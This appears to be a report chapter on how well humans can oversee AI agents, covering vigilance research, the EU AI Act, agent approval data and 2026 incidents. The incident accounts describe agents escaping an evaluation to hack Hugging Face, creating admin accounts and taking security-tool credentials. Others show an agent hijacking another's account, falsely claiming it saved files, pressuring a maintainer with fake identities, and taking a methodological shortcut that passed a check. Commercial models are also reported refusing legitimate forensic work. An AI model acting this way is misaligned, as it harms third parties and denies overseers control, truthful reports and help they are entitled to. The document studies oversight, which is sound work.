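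Bainbridge worried that the first people to monitor automated plants relied on skills they had learned by running those plants by hand, and that their successors would never learn them. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), an opinion essay, applies this to AI. It describes a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts without writing any, and asks when that lawyer will lose the ability to notice that something important is missing.

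Taking over also requires up-to-date knowledge of what the system is doing. Operators of manually controlled plants would sometimes arrive a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for how the plant was behaving. Someone who has to intervene suddenly must act on much less information. Automation can make this worse by compensating for a developing fault, hiding it until it is too large to control, so Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously.

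Bainbridge overstated one point when she wrote, citing Mackworth, that even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The experiments show only that people get worse at watching. Her argument about lost skill matters less if the watcher only has to press a stop button, and she herself recommended automatic shutdown wherever shutdown is simple and cheap. Lost skill matters much more when stopping is dangerous, as with the autonomous ship, or when someone has to work out what an agent has changed before anyone can safely restart the system.

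Some of the best measurements of how long people need to take over from an automated system come from driving. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton had 26 people use a driving simulator with the automation on, either watching the system or reading a newspaper, and prompted them to take back control when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.5 seconds for drivers who were watching and 6 seconds for those who were reading, but individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

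If drivers had been allowed ten seconds to take over, which is generous judged by the medians, the slowest would still have been more than 15 seconds late. That driver took 25.7 seconds, in which a car at 70 miles an hour travels about 800 metres. These drivers had no reason to hurry, and people respond faster in emergencies. But the car told them when to take over, whereas a watcher often has to notice the problem first, as the safety driver in Uber's fatal test-car crash of 2018 needed to. The time condition counts from the start of the danger, so it includes the time the watcher takes to notice.

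### Checking the advice of an AI

In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study of 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI that discriminated or one programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants said that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to overrule the AI.

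Discrimination is hard to see in a single decision, because rejecting any one applicant may look reasonable. The same is true of a misaligned system that errs consistently in one direction. Even a conscientious reviewer may never see the pattern when handling cases one at a time, but someone comparing a thousand decisions might see it immediately.

Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by factual errors in its advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI, and had them make diagnoses with advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Doctors given sound advice scored 85% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73%. If the whole difference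 came from the three flawed cases, the bad advice lowered scores on those cases by about 23 percentage points, so the doctors resisted much of it.

In both experiments, the AI gave advice and waited for the person to decide. An agent is likely to be harder to supervise, because it keeps acting while the person thinks.

### What helps, and by how much

Shorter watches are one of the oldest remedies for the vigilance decrement. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, feedback on performance, or even a telephone call could reduce or eliminate it. In a 1958 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced it. But at best a break makes an observer perform as well as a fresh one, so it might recover the 10 or 20 percentage points lost during a watch, but people would still miss the signals they miss from the start.

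Training can help if it teaches people about the errors themselves. In the two-person crew experiment, students with ordinary instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong recommendations. Those taught about omission and commission errors, and how to prevent them, followed 2.59, or 43%. But the training did not reduce omission errors. Neither telling students that they must verify every recommendation nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each one had a reliable effect.

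People may check an automated system more carefully if they have experienced its failures than if they have only been told about them. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey let some of their 24 participants encounter rare automation failures during training. Those participants later checked more of the evidence behind the system's diagnoses than the others did.

A third remedy is to plant test cases among the real ones. Airports already do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags, mainly to train and assess screeners. Becker and colleagues tested whether planted cases also help people find real targets. Participants looked for a rare letter among similar shapes, and in some blocks the researchers added extra targets and pointed them out after each answer. In a version with 32 students, detection of the real targets rose from 68.0%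 to 75.6%, cutting misses by about a quarter, and false alarms did not rise significantly.

However, the researchers planted one test case for every three real ones. At that rate, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would need more than 3,000 fake ones. The benefit also didn't extend to things the researchers hadn't planted. In a larger version with 160 students, some people searched for two letters but saw only one of them in the test cases. They got better at finding that letter but not the other. Planted cases could therefore help a watcher catch kinds of misbehaviour that somebody has already thought of, but they might not help if a capable AI did something nobody had foreseen.

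Bainbridge objected that artificial failures would make operators stop trusting the system. That is a problem in a factory, but less of one when the watcher's job is to be suspicious. Artificial failures may also increase false alarms, as happened when Wolfe and colleagues inserted bursts of frequent targets with feedback, although people also found more of the rare targets.

Another promising approach is to have people form their own judgement before they see the AI's. behavioralengineer recommends that reviewers examine the evidence and write down a provisional verdict first, but doesn't measure the effect. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of making people think for themselves, including this one, with 199 participants. Together, these methods reduced overreliance on wrong advice compared with showing people an explanation. Participants gave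 the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chooses review software based on staff preferences might choose a less effective design.

Several other sensible ideas have failed. Urging people to pay attention had no effect in Mackworth's experiments. Becker and colleagues list other failed attempts to reduce the prevalence effect, such as making people wait before they answer or using an eye tracker to show them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. In two experiments from 2023 that behavioralengineer cites, explanations from the AI didn't reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it.

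One change to the question removed the prevalence effect completely. Researchers asked people to pick the item that most resembled a target, rather than to say whether a target was present. People then often picked the real target when there was one. They also picked something in every image without a target, which would make the method unworkable for airport screening, and the effect returned as soon as they had to decide whether the chosen item was really a target. But an organisation could use the first step by having a watcher name the most suspicious action of each hour and pass it to an investigator with better evidence. That would produce a fixed and manageable number of false alarms.

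### From students to a real control room

Many of these participants were students who took part for course credit, in sessions lasting an hour or two. The studies of professionals give little reason to think that trained staff with real responsibilities would do far better. The mammographers missed rare cancers, the doctors followed some bad advice, and Skitka reports that a parallel experiment at NASA found automation bias in two-person crews of pilots. That experiment didn't test pilots working alone, so it can't show whether the second pilot helped.

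Experiments may overestimate how well people watch automated systems at work. Participants know they are in an experiment and that faults will probably come, often several in an hour, whereas an employee may watch an agent for months without seeing a serious one. Experiments on students also can't show how skill or suspicion changes over those months. On the other hand, staff have more time than students to learn what is normal for a particular system, and an organisation can investigate a suspicious action for days if it pauses the agent. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how any given watcher would perform. Comparisons, such as between rare and common targets, are more dependable because their direction has been the same across different tasks and for both experts and students.

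A more serious gap is that these experiments lacked an intelligent opponent. The pointer in the Clock Test could not time its jumps to avoid notice, and Skitka's aid had no information about which of its recommendations the students were checking. A rogue AI could choose when to act and make its actions look ordinary. In the experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, feedback made AI systems more convincing without making them right more often. That comes closer to this situation, but those systems had no plan to deceive anybody.

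Airport security tests give some idea of how well people detect a deliberate opponent. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. The second figure comes from undercover tests in the United States, reported in 2015, in which government testers tried to get banned items through. Unlike tumours, the testers were trying to avoid detection, but they couldn't read the screeners' messages or study their habits for months beforehand, as an AI agent with broad access to a company's systems might.

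## What the law asks of human overseers and what records of their work show

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the best-known legal duty of human oversight, lists what overseers must be able to do but sets no minimum for how many of a system's errors they must catch. Records from companies and researchers show how people use similar powers, mostly when supervising programming agents.

### What Article 14 requires

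Article 14 applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the text as amended in July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A provider can build them into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it.

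Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it well enough to detect and deal with "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", and interpret its output correctly. These requirements correspond to the first two of the seven conditions for a sufficient watcher, which are noticing a problem and understanding it.

Another clause, on automation bias, requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" that they may rely on the system too much. This is a weak requirement, since telling students in the flight experiments to verify every recommendation had no reliable effect on their errors.

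Under the remaining clauses, an overseer must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". The safe state requirement matters for systems like the autonomous ship, which would be dangerous to cut off abruptly.

Article 14 has no specific provision on how quickly an overseer must be able to intervene, or on systems that mislead their overseers. A regulator could still argue that nobody "effectively" oversees a system that does its damage before they can reach the stop button. The clause on anomalies would cover a rogue AI's behaviour only if the overseer could see it. Every ability the article lists for overseers is required only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves a lot to the provider's judgement.

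A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The experiments on pairs of watchers support keeping the judgements separate. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. In these settings, a false match could lead to someone's arrest or deportation.

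Providers do not have to comply with any of this yet, so there is no record of how well Article 14 works. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Stand-alone systems, which were due to comply from 2 August 2026, now have until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products such as machinery, toys and lifts, the duties begin on 2 August 2028, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*.

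The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made solely by automated means. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, a token human reviewer doesn't count, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. If an organisation's staff approve everything without looking, its decisions could therefore still be treated as solely automated. Aviation rules restrict the machine as well as requiring human monitoring. Manheim and Homewood note that automatic flight guidance systems may operate only at specified altitudes and speeds and in specified weather, and that people monitor them continuously.

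### Whether a duty to oversee helps

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such policies can do harm. Green reviewed 41 of them and concluded that people can't reliably do what the policies require, and that the policies make flawed systems look legitimate. An agency can adopt a doubtful algorithm, point to the official who has the final say, and blame that official when something goes wrong. Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both to public review.

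The worry about legitimacy has some support. Johann Laux, who researches oversight law at the Oxford Internet Institute, said on its podcast in February 2026 that people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop. If that human is ineffective, the trust is misplaced. Laux also cited Madeleine Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a system's failure, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

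The word "oversight" adds to the problem because it covers two different activities. Manheim and Homewood use "control" for measures taken before or while a system runs to prevent failures. They use "oversight" for work done afterwards or at the level of policy, which detects failures, leads to repairs and gives managers a reason to prevent more of them. Oversight can prevent harm only if it is connected to some form of control, as when the person who receives an alarm can stop the system. Article 14's stop button is a means of control, while an auditor who reads last month's logs is doing oversight. A company that employs only the auditor could truthfully claim to have human oversight, even though nobody could have stopped the system. Manheim and Homewood also object that the Act's premise that oversight works is "asserted without evidence".

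One reply to Green is that a legal duty gives organisations a reason to make oversight work. Without it, a company could leave a high-risk system unwatched, and an employee who asked for more time or a better stop button would have no rule to cite. In response to the duty, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has issued a guideline on Article 14, and international bodies are writing technical standards for human oversight, although Laux said in February that the main one was not near completion.

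But a legal duty can also produce mere paperwork. Laux imagines an employer who gives a new overseer two sheets of paper saying that bias and errors are bad, then ticks a box to confirm that the overseer has been instructed. To learn whether the instructions worked, someone would have to test the overseer, which is slow and expensive. Such tests, if regulators required them, would largely meet Green's demand for evidence. The word "effectively" in Article 14 gives regulators grounds to require them, but nobody will know whether regulators will do so until the duties apply.

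### How often people step in

The best current records of supervision come from programming agents, which are not on the Act's high-risk list unless someone uses them for a purpose it lists. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) analysed a sample of records from GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, covering 3.2 million users in June 2026. People gave instructions only occasionally, and the agent worked through many steps on its own between instructions. The sample contained 13 million sessions and 761 million model calls, or about 59 calls per session, and nearly all the calls were paired with an action. A person checking each action would have had to make dozens of decisions in an average session.

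Many people stop approving each action as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the study that Digital Watch summarised, found that new users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn is the agent's work between receiving an instruction and stopping, and typically lasts about 45 seconds.

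Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, not a loss of interest in supervising. That is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions also liked the agent enough to keep using it, so the difference doesn't prove that individual users changed their habits.

Most of the interruptions also look like ordinary collaboration, so their rate is weak evidence of how many harmful actions people prevent. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the person was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the person already had enough help to carry on alone. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons, though some of the corrections may have stopped one.

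Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking 10,000 actions a day would take 80 irreversible ones daily. Human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. These figures rely on Claude's judgements from limited context, and Anthropic can't see whether a customer has someone checking the results later.

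### What a quick approval means

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests for permission, but Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans it proposes, so they evidently do refuse when the question is substantial. The difference doesn't prove that they are careless about smaller requests, because a plan contains more to disagree with, including matters of taste. A quick approval looks the same in the log whether the user didn't read the request or was an expert who recognised a routine command at a glance.

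The 97% also covers only the permission requests that users have not turned off. As of June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all such requests. About 62% of users had used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about certain commands.

To tell careless approvals from well-founded ones, someone has to plant a request that should be refused. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

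The results also suggest that a human reviewer would add little to the checker. The checker missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those, so using both would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 if they had performed as well on them as they did overall. They therefore tended to miss the same commands as the checker, a pattern called correlated failure.

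The testers were not protecting their own code and had little to lose, so a programmer at work might be more careful. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. Its comparison of real sessions also favors the checker, but is weaker evidence because users chose which mode to work in, so the tasks may have differed. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those using the checker contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested.

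When Anthropic tested the checker on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, the checker missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The checker doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't mislead it, which gives it an advantage over a human who relies on them. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

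### Scientists checking an agent's work

Usage logs record what people clicked but not whether they understood what they were approving. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, examines this problem in a laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test AI agents on scientific tasks.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The team discovered the shortcut only when it examined how the agent had reached its answer.

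Examining how an agent worked can take far longer than checking its answer. Passi and Singh describe a separate study in which five cooperating agents answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

A well-chosen signal can make checking quicker. For a task about the movement of flies' legs, the lead researcher looked at a plot of the left and right front legs. These alternate when a fly walks, so if one line doesn't rise as the other falls, the analysis has gone wrong. But the plot would still look normal if the agent were off by one video frame and attached every label to the wrong moment.

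Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight requires understanding the system, observing what it does, controlling it and intervening in time. They found that builders of agents tend to concentrate on intervention, for example by providing pause buttons, and neglect understanding and observation. One reason is that a confirmation button takes less work to build than a clear record of the agent's actions. Article 14 is more balanced, at least in its wording, because it requires overseers to be able to understand and monitor a system as well as stop it.

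The fieldwork covers a small group of experts, so we can't use it to estimate how often supervisors miss errors. The team mostly reviewed the agents' work afterwards rather than watching them continuously. It had also designed the tasks and knew what a sound method looked like. An ordinary user, who often turns to an agent because they don't know how to do the work, would probably find such errors harder to spot.

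### Incidents that users chose to post

Some users publish their own records when an AI system misbehaves. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, collected such records from X, formerly Twitter. The researchers started with about 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI and contained an image or a link to a conversation. One language model picked out 183,420 posts that might describe an AI acting deceptively or against its user's wishes. A second model scored each of these from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence. After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 698 incidents with a score of at least 5.

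Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, near the bottom of the qualifying range. A score of 5 means that the post contains clear evidence of apparent misalignment or concealment, but that the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the post's credibility is in some doubt. None scored 9 and only one scored 8. In that incident, as in the blackmail experiment, the agent targeted a person who could block it. It had submitted code to a widely used software library, and when the human maintainer rejected the code, it published a blog post attacking the maintainer.

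Other cases show the danger of relying on an agent's own account. One user twice asked a coding agent to verify that it had saved some files. The agent said it had, but it hadn't, and the data was lost. The harm in most of the incidents was limited or easy to repair.

Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. More people were also using agents, so the rise in incidents doesn't show that models became more deceptive. The number of Claude Code users alone doubled between January and mid-February 2026, according to Anthropic. New agents may also have encouraged people to look for strange behaviour and post better evidence of it.

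Posts on X also give a distorted picture, because people are more likely to share something dramatic and many can't share what happens at work. Many X users work in technology, so cases involving software are probably over-represented. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count. They can't calculate a rate, because they don't know how many interactions went well. They also acknowledge that some apparent scheming may be malfunction.

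The collection includes only incidents that somebody eventually noticed, which is its biggest gap for judging human supervision. If an agent completely deceived its user, the user would have had nothing to post.

### Limiting what an agent can reach

If people are poor at approving individual actions, an alternative is to restrict what the agent can affect. The journalist Timothy B. Lee argued for this in mid-2025 in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, published in Understanding AI. While testing Claude Code, Lee often didn't understand the actions he was asked to approve, grew tired of the requests and gave the agent blanket permission for many common commands. Restricting the agent to the folder it was working in was a more useful safeguard.

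Security specialists call this the principle of least privilege, under which each person or program gets only the access it needs. Lee argues that it is easier to apply to AI agents than to employees, who do many different jobs in a week. An organisation can create a separate copy of an agent for each task, put it in a sandbox with only the necessary files, and delete it if the result is bad. People then review the work before using it. Software companies already do this with tests, experienced reviewers and gradual releases.

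Lee thinks this would also limit the damage from an agent that schemes, because organisations have long experience with employees who have ulterior motives. Lee also doesn't expect competition to force companies to abandon human review. If a factory takes months to build, a week spent reviewing the plans adds little delay. A reader objected that a sandbox works only if the agent can't break out of it, and review works only if the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve a bad plan. Lee's argument is weaker against such an agent. It addresses a gradual handover of power to AI, and Lee worries less about a single AI rapidly outgrowing humanity because Lee doesn't really believe in superintelligence.

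Evidence from 2026 supports much of this. The 13.6% detection rate suggests that Lee's difficulty with approvals was common. In two of the year's incidents, the damage depended largely on the access people had given the system, and neither system had to escape a sandbox to cause it. Summer Yue's assistant could delete her emails because she had given it her real mailbox, and Mythos 5 could target a real software project because UK AISI had given it internet access.

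But organisations may not keep the limits strict. Lee expected most sandboxes to contain no real user data, but many people want an agent so that it can handle their email or change a live system. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs network access breaks the isolation. Many sessions start with permission requests switched off, which suggests that users often prefer convenience.

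In some of the incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected, agents recognised a restriction and found a way round it. One agent whose access to a messaging service had been withdrawn took over another agent's account and kept posting. These cases show that a limit has to be enforced by something the agent can't alter, and that it has to cover other agents' accounts as well as the agent's own. They don't refute Lee's stronger proposal of giving each agent a separate virtual machine, because several of the restrictions were settings in the agent's own software.

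Lee's approach still depends on a person to review the finished work. That person has fewer decisions to make and more time for each, which should help. Claude Code's users also push back on plans far more often than on single commands. But the agent in the fruit fly task needed no extra access to produce a misleading result, and a reviewer would have caught it only by checking how the agent did the work.

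## AI incidents of 2026: what the people in charge saw and did

In three incidents from 2026, agents went wrong while somebody was responsible for supervising them. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs for weeks before the company's agents attacked another company. At UK AISI, nobody was watching when agents began to target strangers. Summer Yue watched her agent delete her emails and couldn't make it stop. A different one of the seven conditions failed each time.

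### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Agents went beyond the limits of the test, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 worked together and about 700 joined the attack.

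On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report that gives the sequence from its own side (times are in UTC):

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team noticed odd agent behaviour, including forbidden internet access | The report describes no response |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the evaluation | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it |
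| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | They took the service offline and closed the known routes |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed testing |
| 11–13 July | Nobody at OpenAI noticed as the intrusion peaked | |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that unidentified AI agents had attacked it | OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to ask about its own data |
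| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert at 12:03 about activity inside OpenAI | Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, confirmed the link and blocked the evaluation |

OpenAI found the link about nine days after the break-in began and four days after the victim had made it public.

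This account of what staff did comes from OpenAI alone. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents, but the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

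### Three warnings before the break-in

OpenAI's staff met the first condition, which was to notice, at least three times before the agents reached Hugging Face, but they had more trouble understanding what they noticed.

On 27 June the responders correctly traced the activity to a model's hacking test. The test was also a possible innocent explanation, because a model taking one will naturally do things that look like hacking. OpenAI doesn't say why the on-call staff thought the run could continue. Agents had taken control of the internal software service on 26 June, but responders found evidence of this only on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had crashed the service. Without knowing how many similar alerts the staff had rightly dismissed, it is hard to judge whether letting the run continue was careless. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, "some early signals" could have triggered an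 earlier response.

OpenAI responded much more strongly on 5 July, but it treated the problem as a software flaw. It repaired the flaw, reported it to the software's maker and resumed testing. Wijk and colleagues report that the new experiments involved at least tens of thousands of agents. The repair had closed one way out, but the agents still had the same reasons to look for another, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July.

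Part of the trouble was that in early July the significance of the agents' coordination was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents, although an internal team had seen some of it in May. The seven conditions describe a single watcher, but in a large company one team may notice a problem, another may be able to understand it, and a manager may have the authority to act. The conditions then hold only if these people share information quickly enough. OpenAI now plans to define which teams must take part in responding to such an incident and who may pause or terminate an activity, which suggests that neither was clear enough in July.

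Staff may also have underestimated the models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that models are now so capable "in so many dimensions" that people can lose track of any one of them (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

### What nobody was reading

The clearest evidence was in the agents' written reasoning, where many stated plainly that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read such reasoning, but it used them mainly on its internal programming agents and not on research tests. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate because it failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation.

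Wijk and colleagues could not have read everything themselves. They received about 1,300 transcripts, most of them many millions of tokens long. A token is a word or part of a word, and a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take about 50 hours to read. Even if each transcript were only a million tokens long, one person would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all.

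The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have, so they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. An organisation that uses one copy of a model to check another has the same problem.

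The agents did not alert a human either. A search of the transcripts found between three and six that considered it, and none that tried. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. A few raised their concerns with other agents instead. An obvious channel for reaching a person might have helped those that saw no easy way to report. But we shouldn't expect much from it, because over 90% of the 533 agents already established in the group when the attack began soon joined in.

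### Stopping the agents

After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the test runs. During that time the agents gained control of more of OpenAI's systems and obtained credentials belonging to the security tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used the credentials to blind the tool, but doing so would have removed the human watcher's best source of information.

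Responders also had to do more than stop the runs. Early on 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything that used the family of research models behind the attack, but on 29 July they shut down another version that they had since found running. Shutting down a system like this involves a search, and the people searching need an accurate list of what is running and where.

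By then the attack on Hugging Face had long been over, but no decision by OpenAI's staff had ended it. At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents, including all of the most important coordinators, stopped at once. Wijk and colleagues suspect an outside process killed them but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

Hugging Face also had trouble spotting the intruders, who moved through its systems over a weekend. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an automated system that uses language models to separate real signals from noise brought the attack to light. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones page somebody within minutes on any day of the week. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises the company's later report, says that several security tools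 had produced signals, but nobody raised the severity of the alerts as they should have.

Hugging Face's staff then had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. They tried commercial AI models, but the models refused much of the work because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The staff switched to a Chinese model, which they could run on their own computers, and did in hours what would usually have taken days. Human watchers may need AI to understand an incident of this size, so an organisation should find out beforehand whether its AI will do this work.

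### OpenAI's paging and pause rule

OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to research tests, and OpenAI describes a new rule for what happens when a monitor finds something:

1. The system notifies security and research staff, with a goal of doing so within 30 minutes of the worrying activity coming to light.
2. The most severe alerts, such as a violation of a critical security boundary, page somebody at any hour, and that person may end the experiment.
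3. If the teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
4. If nobody answers the page within a short time, a system that OpenAI was still building in August would terminate the evaluation automatically.

The most important change is that staff would need a reason to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop it and didn't find one. Under the new rule, a watcher who doesn't understand what an agent is doing no longer has to work it out before acting. The planned automatic termination goes further, because it would provide protection even when the watcher is asleep, overwhelmed or away from the phone.

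The rule also sets a time limit of about an hour. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of roughly 160 an hour, rising to about 320 an hour on the busiest day. Most of these actions failed. The agents gained administrator access across several parts of Hugging Face's systems nearly 13 hours after running their first command there. A pause within an hour of that command would have prevented most of the damage, but not the theft of some confidential data, which had begun earlier that day. If the agents had been faster, the same pause would have prevented less.

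How well the rule works will depend on how OpenAI grades its alerts. Only the most severe ones page somebody, and in August OpenAI was still developing its framework for deciding which behaviour counts as severe enough. The network activity that triggered the alert on 27 June might not have qualified. If staff had to pause a large experiment every few days because they couldn't dismiss a false alarm in half an hour, they would be under pressure to reserve the top grade for fewer and fewer cases. The rule also relies on people following it. OpenAI says teams are "expected to pause", but researchers with a deadline might be slow to do so.

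OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been by about 10 July. The claim is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about what they were doing. But OpenAI judged its monitor against an incident it had already studied in detail, and it gives no false alarm rate. A monitor that flagged every hacking test would also have caught this one. A model that reveals less in its reasoning, as OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra does, may also be harder to catch.

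OpenAI's staff received an alert two weeks before the breach, investigated it and let the test continue. That warning would have helped only if the person who answered it had also followed the rule about pausing.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

UK AISI's incident began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed its own. The institute was testing seven models on two simulated computer networks, in 122 runs. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, across 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The institute has since used a replay to study why Mythos 5 behaved this way, but the more basic question about supervision is why nobody saw it happening.

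The institute had general security monitoring but did not monitor evaluations as they ran. It had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Some of the unsanctioned activity went unnoticed for up to three days.

On the morning of 28 July, general monitoring flagged an unusual transfer of data from one of the test systems. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found that the agent had submitted malicious code to a real software project. Within an hour of the alert, staff had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models. They spent days working out what had happened.

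Once the alert arrived, the watchers did nearly everything right. They understood enough to be worried, decided to act, and had the authority and means to do so. They were also much quicker than OpenAI's responders on 19 July, though the comparison is a little unfair because OpenAI had far more agents to deal with and less reason to expect anything so serious. By 28 July, everyone in the field had heard about Hugging Face. The institute already knew about it when it left its agents on the open internet without live monitoring.

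The monitoring raised the alert because it detected the data transfer, not the agent's attempts to deceive people. An agent that sent the same messages without making a suspicious transfer might have carried on for longer.

### The maintainer who refused

The maintainer of the software project, who didn't work for the institute, stopped the most serious attack. The agent used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept its code, and the maintainer refused. This was the one clear success by a human watcher in the three incidents, and the maintainer didn't have the training or tools that OpenAI's responders had.

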